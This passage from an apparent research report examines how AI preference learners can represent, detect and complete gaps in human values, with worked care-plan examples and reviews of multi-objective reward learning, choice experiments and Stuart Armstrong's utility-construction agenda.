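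Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate this with options that are single numbers and a simulated person who has two utility functions. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and option 2.8 has 7.25 and 1.79, so she accepts only 6.8 from that pair. Option 5.2 has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88, which is worse than 6.8 on the first function but better on the second, so she accepts both 5.2 and 6.8 when offered that pair. From 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered the two functions up to transformations that preserve the order of their values.

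This shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The example does not test the learner on a human being or on answers that break the rule it assumes. The options also vary along only one line, which makes them much simpler than care plans or written responses.

Even with perfect data, the learned functions don't have meaningful units. The learner could rescale one function without changing any of the choices, so worst-case value and minimax regret would depend on an arbitrary scale. The learner also assumes that no two options have the same utility on any function. If the woman accepts two plans because she finds them equally good, it will infer a trade-off between them.

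Longer lists raise another problem. From a list of A, B and D, the woman should accept only A and B, because D is not E-admissible. But the formula that Benavoli and colleagues use to score an answer requires only that no accepted option is worse than another on both functions, and that no rejected option beats all the accepted ones on either function. It gives a perfect score whether she accepts only A and B or all three. The learner therefore cannot use such an answer to tell E-admissibility from maximality, although these rules disagree about D.

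### Comparison-based reinforcement learning

A learner could also offer separate answers for ties and incomparable options. Drago and colleagues do this in what they call comparison-based reinforcement learning. A person compares two trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions, and chooses one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, "indifferent" or "incomparable".

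The learner assumes that each trajectory has d utilities, one for each objective. Write δ₁, …, δ_d for the differences in utility between the first trajectory and the second. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each label a score:

- first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: γ × spread + β

The spread is the square root of the summed squared deviations of the differences from their mean. It is large when one trajectory is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. The parameters α and β set how readily the person gives the two labels, and γ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four labels' scores.

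With a single objective and no "incomparable" label, the formula reduces to Davidson's model of ties. Removing the "indifferent" label as well gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

In the care plan example, suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the two objectives are the raw scores for independence and safety, the differences between A and B are 5 and −5. Their sum is 0 and their spread is √50, or about 7.07, so "incomparable" has a score of about 3.54. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 2.72 and 34.3, so the probability of "incomparable" is 0.88.

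But a plan's values at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are also a natural choice of objectives, since they reproduce the woman's own ranking. The differences between A and B are then only −1 and 1. The table also shows the effect of multiplying both values by 5.

| Comparison and objectives | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, raw scores | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
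| A and B, values at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A and B, the same values × 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| A+ and A, values at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| A+ and A, the same values × 5 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

At the original scale, "indifferent" is the most likely label both for an unranked pair and for a clear but small improvement. Multiplying the utilities by 5 makes the most likely label correct in both cases without changing any ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine which labels the model predicts. In this model, scale represents how decisively a person responds to differences, and a designer who sets the utilities or the parameters by hand has to choose the two together.

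### Why training can stop at a poor answer

Training minimises a loss, which for each recorded label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label. Finding the minimum is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because any local minimum is then also a global minimum. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference in utility.

An "incomparable" label makes this impossible. Differences of 5 and −5 give the label a probability of 0.88, and so do differences of −5 and 5. Halfway between them, both differences are 0 and the probability is only 0.17, so the loss is low at both ends and high in the middle.

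Drago and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond their own formula. No model with two or more objectives can have a convex loss for all four labels if it meets three reasonable conditions for extreme cases. If one option becomes far better on every objective, the most likely label should be that it is better. As all the differences approach zero, the most likely label should be "indifferent". If an option becomes far better on some objectives and far worse on others, the most likely label should be "incomparable".

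The key step is to follow a line along which one objective improves as another gets worse. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" has to be the most likely of the four labels, so its probability stays above one quarter and its loss stays bounded. A convex function that stays bounded at both ends of an infinite line must be constant, so "incomparable" would be equally likely everywhere on the line. Similar reasoning about the other labels implies that "indifferent" has a probability of zero along the whole line, even in the middle, where it should be the most likely label.

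If training finds the best possible parameters, the error in the predicted labels shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons. If training may instead stop at a local minimum, the bound on the error has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. This term is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest for the people whose gaps in preference the method should find. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that avoids the extra term by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave open how to do this efficiently for three or more.

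### What the labels reveal about the objectives

A learner can predict every label perfectly without having identified the person's objectives. The formula depends only on the sum of the differences and on their spread. Drago and colleagues prove that, with a varied enough set of comparisons, the labels determine the sum of the utilities up to a constant. The size of the conflict between the objectives cannot be separated from γ using the labels, because doubling the conflict and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged.

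In the care example, the size of the conflict corresponds to the range of acceptable weights. Suppose the two objectives are a plan's values at weights of 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. The sum of their differences does not depend on r, and the spread is proportional to r, so the labels depend only on γ × r. A woman with acceptable weights from 0.4 to 0.6 and γ = 0.5 would therefore give each label with the same probability as a woman with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and γ = 0.25. But only the first woman ranks A above a plan that scores (4, 5), because A is better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, while at a weight of 0.3 A is worth 4.5 and the other plan 4.7.

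Drago and colleagues suggest a further condition that narrows the possibilities. If one option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, "better" should be more likely than "incomparable". For two objectives, the model guarantees this if γ is below about 0.71. In the care example, r must then be more than about 0.07, so the labels still fit ranges as narrow as about 0.43 to 0.57 or as wide as 0 to 1. This kind of learner can establish that the woman's values conflict, but the number of plans her values leave unranked depends on the designer's choice of γ.

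With three or more objectives, the labels leave further ambiguity because a learner can rotate the objectives into one another in infinitely many ways without changing their sum or spread. If care plans also had scores for company, each learned objective might mix independence, safety and company. With two objectives, the only ambiguities are the scale of the conflict and which objective is which.

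These ambiguities do less harm when the learner only has to find good behaviour. Drago and colleagues study the Pareto front, the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that no other policy beats on all objectives. A policy that is best for the average of the learned objectives is also best for the average of the true ones. With two objectives and a γ at least as large as the true one, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three objectives, this guarantee is exact only for nearly equal weightings and approximate for others. They consider the guarantees too weak to be useful with more than three objectives.

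The guarantee does not ensure that the learner finds every reasonable plan. If the designer sets γ to twice its true value, the learned range of weights in the care example shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. Every plan that is best at one of those weights is still a reasonable choice. But the learner overlooks a plan that scores (1, 9.5), which is better than both A and B at a weight of 0.4 and worse than B from about 0.43 upwards. It also ranks a plan that scores (8, 4) above B, although B is better at 0.4. A value of γ that is safe for choosing a plan can therefore be wrong for reporting which plans the woman's values leave unranked.

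The only experiment uses a five-by-five grid and an artificial expert that labels trajectories according to the model, with the same parameters as in the worked example. In each of ten runs, the learner received 5,000 comparisons of 20-step trajectories. When the two objectives were reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learner recovered both reward patterns well, apart from constant shifts. When avoiding obstacles was added as a third objective, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the learned rewards for the other two, as the theory predicts. Drago and colleagues gave the learner the true value of γ, so the experiment did not test the ambiguity about the size of the conflict. They leave tests with irrational experts and other environments for future work.

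Other methods reduce the ambiguity by asking people for more information. Some collect a separate comparison for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Mu and colleagues (2025) instead show people a weighting of the objectives with each pair and ask which option is better under that weighting. Drago and colleagues object that this requires people to put numbers on their utilities. For the care plans, separate comparisons would show that A offers more independence and B more safety, and a question with a stated weight would show which plan is better at that weight. Neither would show which weights the woman accepts. She reveals those by accepting or refusing particular trades, such as 3 points of independence for 2 of safety.

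## Gaps in values and gaps in knowledge

Suppose a learner is ranking care plans for a woman and has narrowed the weight on independence to between 0.4 and 0.6. The range may remain because the learner doesn't know her exact weight, because her values don't determine one, or because several people disagree about it. The partial ranking of the plans is the same in every case, but asking more questions can complete the ranking only if the range comes from the learner's ignorance.

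### Three sources of the same range

The learner's ignorance can produce the range. Suppose the woman has a complete ranking, with a weight of 0.47, and has told the learner that plans A and B are each at least as good as a plan that scores (5, 5). Those two answers show only that her weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner has asked nothing else.

A woman whose values have a gap gives the same two answers, because A and B are each at least as good as (5, 5) at every weight she accepts.

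Disagreement can produce the range. For example, the woman's daughter might use a weight of 0.4 and her son a weight of 0.6, with the learner ranking one plan above another only when both children do. Requiring agreement at those two weights gives the same partial ranking as requiring it at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the children's shared ranking matches that of the woman with a gap in her values.

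Ignorance also has two forms, because the woman may not know her own weight. Epistemicists think all apparent gaps are of this kind. The table shows how each possibility would affect further answers.

| Question | Only the learner is ignorant | She does not know her own weight | Her values have a gap | Her children disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | B | No answer | Neither is better | Daughter B, son A |
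| A+ or B? | A+ | No answer | Neither is better | Daughter B, son A+ |
| Would more questions narrow the range? | Yes | Only if they help her find her weight | No | No |

A learner can find out whether it has asked too little, or whether a family disagrees, by asking each person one direct question. It is much harder to tell whether a woman doesn't know how much weight she gives each of her values or has a gap in the values themselves, because she declines to choose in both cases.

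### When more comparisons do not help

A learner may never find out what a person prefers if it asks the wrong kind of question, even if it asks many. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove this for language models trained on ordinal comparisons, which record which of two responses is better but not by how much. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question where only style matters. Two developers could agree on the better response to each prompt but prefer different models because they weigh the prompts differently. Their comparisons would be identical, however many they made. No algorithm that uses only such data can always select the model its developer prefers.

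The same thing happens in the care example if the learner asks only about plans that differ in one score, such as (8, 3) against (7, 3). Every weight between 0 and 1 gives the same answers, so asking more of these questions would not narrow the range.

The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences are complete, so the unresolved trade-off is purely a gap in knowledge. The theorem also applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons between whole models would reveal the trade-off, although Whitfill and Slocum point out that a person might need weeks to decide which of two models they prefer.

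One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. Five people stated amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, but did not have to pay them. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone.

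This remedy would hide a gap in values. Suppose the learner asks the woman how many points of safety would make up for losing one point of independence. The answer is 0.67 at a weight of 0.4 and 1.5 at a weight of 0.6. If she has to give one number and says 1, the learner infers a weight of 0.5 and a complete ranking. Asking for an amount is therefore a kind of forced choice.

### Wang's Identification Problem

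Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise unranked options, which he calls the Identification Problem. He considers three techniques that might seem to solve it.

An agent that maximises a single weighted score cannot find a gap, because a single score ranks every pair.

Wang's example of a Pareto front comes from a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers and plotted those that could not improve on one goal without doing worse on another. One option on a front can still be clearly better than another. Plan A and the badly run residential home can both be on a front, but A is better at every acceptable weight. Two options on a front can also be equally good. A consumer may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, even though switching either way means giving up some of one fruit.

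Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the available actions. It is high when the agent gives two options a probability of 50% each. That can happen because the options are unranked or equally good, or because the agent lacks information.

Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that give slightly different weights to the objectives. If all the models rank the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all give two options the same value, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the agent classifies the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually leaves the rankings in conflict, as the small-improvement test requires. In this report's terms, the ensemble is a multi-utility representation.

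The ensemble handles ties poorly, which was one of Wang's objections to Pareto fronts. If its models use at least two different weights on two scores, they can all value two plans equally only if the plans have identical scores. The consumer's two bundles tie only when the weight on apples is exactly 0.6. An ensemble with weights on both sides of 0.6 would classify the choice as hard even though the consumer is indifferent.

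Wang's ensemble also does not distinguish a gap in values from uncertainty. Its reward models can disagree because several weights are acceptable, or because the data do not reveal which weight is correct. Wang compares his proposal with robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when some quantities are uncertain. He says that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one of them is correct, while his ensemble uses separate, precise weights and assumes that none is uniquely correct. But models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 produce the same ranking as the continuous range between them. The two methods then differ only in whether they assume that one weight is correct, and the designer has to supply that assumption.

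An ensemble can therefore store a gap that someone has already found by other means. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration and does not test it. If its weights came from people's choices, it would inherit what he calls the unreliability problem. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deliberating, and the record of the choice is the same in all three cases.

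### Indifference or indecision

In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way to distinguish indifference from indecision by looking at a person's choices. A person who would accept either of two options is indifferent if they are interchangeable in all her other choices, and indecisive if swapping one for the other sometimes changes what she accepts. The woman in the care example accepts either A or B. She accepts only A+ when the choice is between A+ and A, but accepts either when the choice is between A+ and B. A and B are therefore not interchangeable, so she is indecisive between them.

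This is the small-improvement test applied to choices. A series of larger improvements would also measure the gap. If A's safety score rises gradually from 3, she should stop accepting B once the score passes about 4.7.

To apply the criterion, a learner has to know every option a person would accept, not just the one she takes. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and their choices typically revealed more than three cases of indifference. Accepting several options is therefore often a sign of indifference. The criterion also doesn't distinguish a gap in values from ignorance of one's own ranking, since a woman who does not know how much weight she gives each value may accept the same plans as one whose values do not determine those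 weights.

### Letting people say they cannot rank

A more direct test is to offer "unranked" as an answer. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because people would need to distinguish unranked options from equally good ones and from ones they are unsure how to rank.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried something close to it with 639 people online. Participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a later date would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know how they ranked them. Each participant made 50 comparisons in this form and the same 50 as forced choices.

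The payment scheme gave people a reason to answer honestly. An algorithm predicted a participant's choice in a question she never faced, and she was paid based on that prediction. The algorithm used her rankings and ignored the comparisons she had marked "don't know". If the researchers had instead picked a gamble at random after each "don't know", people who like to randomise might have given that answer to get the random pick.

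That answer made up only 2% to 3% of all answers, though 39% of participants gave it at least once. Those participants gave it in an average of 3.3 of 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, the share of participants who gave it rose to 76%.

Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether the gaps came from beliefs about the word of the day or from tastes, which here means attitudes to risk. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) formally distinguishes these two kinds of indecision. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers stated the probability, the share reporting a gap was about the same as in the main experiment. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps came from tastes, in which case information about the probabilities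 would not have closed them.

A person may also not know her own tastes. When the researchers asked people why they had used the fourth answer, 75% said they were unsure of their own preference, and 17% said they could not see how to compare the two options. Those who were unsure may have had a preference they could not identify, or no preference at all. The experiment therefore shows that people can report difficulty separately from indifference, but not that their values have a gap whenever they do so.

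### Repeating the question

A person who has no preference may change her answer when she faces the same question again. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), a large majority of participants gave different answers to repeated questions, even when the repetitions came in a row and participants knew this in advance. Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation.

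Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often treat such changes as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. By that standard, almost everyone has gaps in their preferences. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 95% of participants at least once reported a strict preference for one gamble and then chose the other when forced to choose. Some of these reversals were probably mistakes. But people reversed most often on the comparisons that other participants said they could not rank, which random mistakes would not explain. Those comparisons were evidently difficult, but they would also be difficult if people had rankings that were hard to discover.

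### Paying to wait

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume that preferences are complete. One way to avoid this assumption is to let people pay to postpone the choice. Someone who already ranks the options, or finds them equally good, has no reason to pay for more time.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete*, let participants postpone choices between lotteries and sure amounts to a later session at a small cost. Some participants postponed, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Costa‐Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods and also charged a small cost for postponing. In their experiment, people who could postpone chose more consistently than those who could not.

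Giving something up to postpone a choice may be better evidence of ignorance than of a gap in values. Suppose the woman thinks that one weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct, considers all of them equally likely, and expects to learn the correct one by tomorrow. If she chooses now, either plan has an expected value of 5.5. If she waits, she can choose the better plan for the weight she learns, which averages 5.75, so waiting is worth up to 0.25 points to her. If she instead accepts every weight in that range and expects to accept them all tomorrow, she gains nothing by waiting. We can infer incomplete preferences from postponement only if we also assume that people with gaps in their values like to keep their options open.

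A learner would find out more by asking again after the delay. If the woman has tried a week in the residential home and now ranks B above A, she may have discovered how she weighs the values at stake. If she still cannot rank the plans and expects nothing else to help, a gap in her values becomes more plausible.

### Choosing a coin toss

People who cannot rank two options may prefer to leave the choice to chance. Agranov and Ortoleva measured how often people do this in *Ranges of Randomization*. In one question, students chose between a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances and a sure amount that rose from row to row. In each row they could take either option or choose their probability of receiving the lottery instead of the sure amount, in steps of 10%. Someone with complete preferences who maximises expected utility would mix the two in at most one row, where they were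 equally good.

Of the 148 students in the main analysis, 79% mixed in more than one row of at least one question, and 55% did so in all three questions. In the question about the $20 lottery, those who mixed did so on average for sure amounts from $5.30 to $11.90. When the students had to choose one option in each row of an ordinary list, 28% switched back and forth at least once, and almost all of them had also chosen to mix. This suggests that some inconsistency in forced choices is not just carelessness.

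Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied choices with unclear probabilities. In their first experiment, about half the participants made choices inconsistent with complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence, the condition that mixing both options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. They designed the second experiment to distinguish models with incomplete preferences from models that keep completeness and relax this condition. They report that the choices of about half the participants fitted a version of Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, and that neither mistakes nor distorted probabilities explained the pattern. But the gaps in that theory come from beliefs, so the result is not direct evidence of gaps in values.

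The care example shows why it is hard to infer a gap from randomisation. An even chance of A or B is worth 5.5 at every acceptable weight, while A alone is worth between 5.0 and 6.0, so the coin toss and plan A are unranked. A woman with a gap may toss the coin, but her values do not require it. Someone who ranks options by worst-case value has a complete ranking and strictly prefers the coin toss, by 5.5 to 5.0. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that complete preferences of this general kind, which favour mixtures, could explain their results.

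Later experiments designed to separate the explanations have led to different conclusions. *Difficult Decisions* describes a test of whether a broad class of complete preferences could explain people's choices. Choices that did not fit ordinary expected utility usually failed this test too, and people who made such choices were more likely to randomise deliberately. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, finds that stochastic choice (behaviour that varies at random) explains most mixing, while incomplete preferences explain only a small share.

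The estimated frequency of gaps therefore depends heavily on the method. Most of these experiments also involve small sums of money, which can be compared on a single scale, so they provide little evidence about how often people would fail to rank plans that trade independence against safety.

### Preferences formed by the question

A question can also create the preference it is meant to measure. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared two ways of asking about options scored on two criteria. In a choice question, a person picks one of two options. In a matching question, one score is missing, and the person fills in the value that would make the options equally good. The two methods produced systematically different preferences.

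Suppose the family asks the woman how safe a residential home with an independence score of 3 would have to be to match plan A. If she says 7, then plan B, with a safety score of 8, must be better than A. But she might still pick A if asked to choose between A and B directly. Her answer of 7 implies a weight of about 0.44, while choosing A implies a weight of at least 0.5. Both weights are acceptable, so she may have had a different one in mind for each question.

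The wording of a question can have a similar effect. A designer can restore completeness by using only one kind of question and one description of each option, but the resulting ranking then partly reflects the method. A learner could instead vary both between occasions. If the woman's answer changes with the format or wording, she probably had no settled preference beforehand.

Stable answers are only weak evidence that a person's preferences are complete. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that their participants may have adopted rules of thumb to complete their preferences, in which case the experiment undercounts gaps. Someone who always picks the gamble with the higher minimum payoff will seem to have a clear ranking, even if she adopted that rule only because the researchers asked her to choose.

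A preference can still be genuine if the learner's question prompted it. If the woman considers the plans because the learner asked, and commits herself to staying at home, Chang would say that she now has more reason to choose A. The learner should record the new preference, but should not infer that she ranked A higher all along, or that she would have ranked it higher if the learner had asked differently.

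### Disagreement within a group

The unanimity rule works much the same way for a family as for a single person with several acceptable weights. It ranks one plan above another only if no member of the family disagrees. But the number of people on each side matters, unlike the number of functions in one person's set. If ten relatives use a weight of 0.4 and one uses 0.6, the unanimity ranking is the same as for one daughter and one son. A single relative can therefore leave A and B unranked against the wishes of ten others.

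The classic alternative is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every member of a group and the group itself satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions. In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended the theorem to people and groups with incomplete preferences, each represented by a set of utility functions. If the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, then each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum that uses one function from each member's set.

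Suppose the daughter accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.5 and the son accepts weights from 0.5 to 0.6. Adding one of her functions to one of his always gives one with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, up to a change of scale. The theorem does not determine how many of these functions the family should use, so the family could use the whole range or only the weight 0.45. A family can therefore have a complete ranking even if both members have gaps in theirs, and it can have gaps even if neither member does. A learner given only the family's range of 0.4 to 0.6 cannot determine whether the daughter and son disagree or are each undecided.

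Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep track of how many people hold each view. They train a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of the ensemble's weight on reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

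Suppose the weights in a large population are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. Then 50% of people prefer A to B, and 73% prefer A+ to B. An ensemble can match both figures with three functions: one with a weight of 0.4 and a 27% share, one with 0.48 and 23%, and one with 0.55 and 50%. The functions for 0.4 and 0.6 alone could not match both, because they would give the same percentage for each comparison. Those two extreme functions are enough for the unanimity rule, but calibration also depends on the people in between.

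Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an error of at most ε grows no faster than 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, so they add functions one at a time, training each on the errors left by the existing ones. They tested this on four datasets with ensembles of up to eight functions. Two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, and the gains tapered off around six.

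They also prove that a designer can remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. This is reasonable if the aim is to match overall shares, but it can change a unanimity ranking. If the function for 0.4 had a share of only 2% and the designer removed it, the remaining functions would all rank A+ above B. An ensemble trained for calibration therefore does not reliably show which options a group leaves unranked.

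Calibration also doesn't show where a split comes from. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person has a definite preference between any two responses, and their method does not record who gave which answer. They acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences would produce the same shares. If half of all answers favour A over B, half the people may always prefer A and the other half B, or everyone may be undecided and pick at random. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these cases. People with definite preferences should mostly repeat their answers, while undecided people should often switch, unless they remember their first answer and stick to it.

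## Turning a partial ranking into one utility function

A learner that has found a partial ranking can keep it or complete it by ranking the remaining pairs. In the care example, the learner would complete the ranking by choosing one weight on independence between 0.4 and 0.6. Any weight strictly inside that range preserves every ranking the woman already has, so completion only adds rankings. The dispute is over whether a learner should add them and what determines which ones it adds.

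### The case for completion

A system has to act even when its options are unranked. A commenter on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, an online essay on incommensurability and AI safety, argues that incommensurable values are implausible as a basis for action, because every action has some chance of trading one value against another. A family that picks plan A over plan B gives up five points of safety for five points of independence, even if it believes no exchange rate exists between the two.

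If a system makes such trades consistently, an observer may be unable to distinguish it from one with a complete ranking. Keeping to one weight also protects the system from money pumps, but any acceptable weight would do this equally well, so avoiding money pumps is no reason to choose a particular one.

The practical arguments for a single utility function are stronger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose the standard use of utility functions but grant that much of their usefulness comes from being compact. A list of comparisons takes up far more space and gives little guidance about options not on it. A single function also gives an algorithm one number to increase and makes the system easier to check. If the system picks plan A, an auditor with one function can test whether A was the best plan, whereas with a set of functions the auditor can often establish only that no other plan beat A.

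The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had two further reasons. He thought that utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preferences when a system modifies itself, and that they are easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

### Armstrong's research agenda

In June 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a utility function from one person's preferences at a single point in time. He accepted that human preferences are changeable, contradictory and underdefined. He aimed to build an adequate function from them rather than discover one the person already had.

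The utility function is built from what Armstrong called partial preferences. His post *Partial preferences and models* defines them as comparisons within a person's mental model, which puts a few variables in the foreground and leaves the rest in the background. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home may think about tiredness and lateness, but not about Sweden's GDP. One foreground value is better than another if it makes the world better for every ordinary setting of the background. For example, the woman may think more independence is better, other things being equal. This ranks plan A+ above A but not A against B, because A and B also differ in safety.

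Armstrong looked for preferences in mental models because he and Mindermann had argued in 2018 that one cannot infer preferences from behaviour without further assumptions. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues a goal competently and one who pursues the opposite goal and always fails. He therefore proposed a system that would use short hypothetical questions, worded to avoid creating the preferences they were meant to find.

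*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the next stage, in which the system sorts the partial preferences into levels and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. The higher levels contain meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, which raise or lower the importance of the preferences below them. A woman who wants her preferences to be consistent might therefore endorse completing her ranking, though that wish would not determine which weight the system should use.

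### From a preorder to a utility function

The first definition compared only two foreground values at a time, so it could not express a preference such as "the more people smile, the better". Armstrong replaced it with a preorder, or partial ranking. He converted a preorder into a utility function as follows:

1. Merge any options that are each at least as good as the other. This turns a cycle into a single item.
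2. Divide the items into groups with no rankings between them. In the simplest case, each group is a chain that runs from worst to best.
3. Give the members of a chain with n + 1 items the values −n, −n + 2, and so on up to n. Every chain then has an average of 0, and an item that is unranked against everything else gets 0.

If a group branches, the method keeps the order and makes the steps between neighbouring items as even as it can.

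For the plans A, A+ and B, the function assigns −1 to A, 1 to A+ and 0 to B. It ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the woman doesn't rank B against either of them. If the list also includes B+, which scores (3, 9), B gets −1 and ties with A. So the completed ranking of A and B depends on which other plans are on the list, as it did for a learner trained on forced choices.

A commenter pointed out a worse consequence, which is that if one chain orders worlds in which everyone's needs are met and another orders worlds of extreme poverty, the method gives both chains the same average value. Armstrong defended this in *Toy model piece #5*, arguing that the system has no information to distinguish the chains. That is a reason not to favour either chain, but giving them equal averages still compares them.

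### Why adding normalised utilities failed

Armstrong first proposed turning each of a person's many partial preferences into a utility function on a standard scale and adding the results. *Toy model piece #5* gives a counterexample. In it (with the options relabelled here), a person makes five equally strong comparisons: P is better than Q and R, and Q is better than R, S and T. Each comparison adds 0.5 to the better option, subtracts 0.5 from the worse one, and adds 0 to the others.

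| Option | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | Sum of utilities | Utility under the revised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.67 |
| S | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| T | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

P and Q tie, even though the person ranked P above Q. If Q also beat a sixth option, it would rank above P. The error arises because each function assigns 0 to the options outside its comparison, as if the person were indifferent about them. Q gains from beating S and T, which the person never compared with P.

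The revised method looks for utilities whose differences match the strengths of the comparisons as closely as possible. It minimises the sum of

s × (s − (u(x) − u(y)))²

over all comparisons, where x is the better option, y is the worse one and s is the strength of the preference. Options that a comparison leaves out no longer affect its term, and P comes out above Q.

The revised method can still reverse a direct ranking if the strengths conflict. Suppose the person prefers P to Q with strength 1, Q to R with strength 4, and P to R with strength 1. With R's utility set to 0, the best fit gives Q about 3.6 and P about 2.8. The function therefore ranks Q above P, even though the person's ranking of the three was consistent.

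The method also needs equal averages whenever the comparisons fall into unconnected groups. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019) shows the result with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes arriving on a conveyor belt. The robot prefers that objects not move further along the belt, but has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one elsewhere. Equal averages give an egg at the start of the belt a positive value, higher than an egg on the floor, although nothing about being on the belt is good. Armstrong calls these "very odd values". The robot would keep them if it didn't also have a meta-preference that only the bins should matter.

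### What became of the programme

Armstrong later concentrated on how to extend a person's values to unfamiliar situations. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA* (March 2022), he answered questions about his new company, Aligned AI, which considered solving this problem "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) explains that the concepts behind a goal can break down in new circumstances. The system then has to extend them, much as physicists extended the concept of energy to relativity. Armstrong thought this work included almost all his earlier ideas.

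One of the company's aims was to move away from giving a system a single goal. A system trained on videos of happy people might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should produce more such videos. Armstrong wanted it to consider both readings and pursue both goals. The readings reflect uncertainty about what the designers meant, and the system would still need a way to compare the two goals when they conflict.

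### The scaling problem

Armstrong's revised method uses the strength of each preference. A learner with only rankings lacks this information, so it has to choose a scale for each utility function before it can add them. In the care example, the functions for weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give plan A values of 5 and 6, and plan B values of 6 and 5, so each plan totals 11. If we multiply the second function by 10, it represents the same preferences, but A's total is then 65 and B's is 56.

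That new sum ranks the plans exactly as a weight of about 0.58 does. Adding the two functions with any positive multipliers amounts to choosing a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so a designer who chooses the scales also chooses the weight.

Normalisation rules are meant to avoid an arbitrary scale by using the values of the options on a list. For a list of A, B and A+, the table shows the sum of the normalised functions under each of three such rules.

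| Rule | A | B | A+ | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 0.50 |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.48 |
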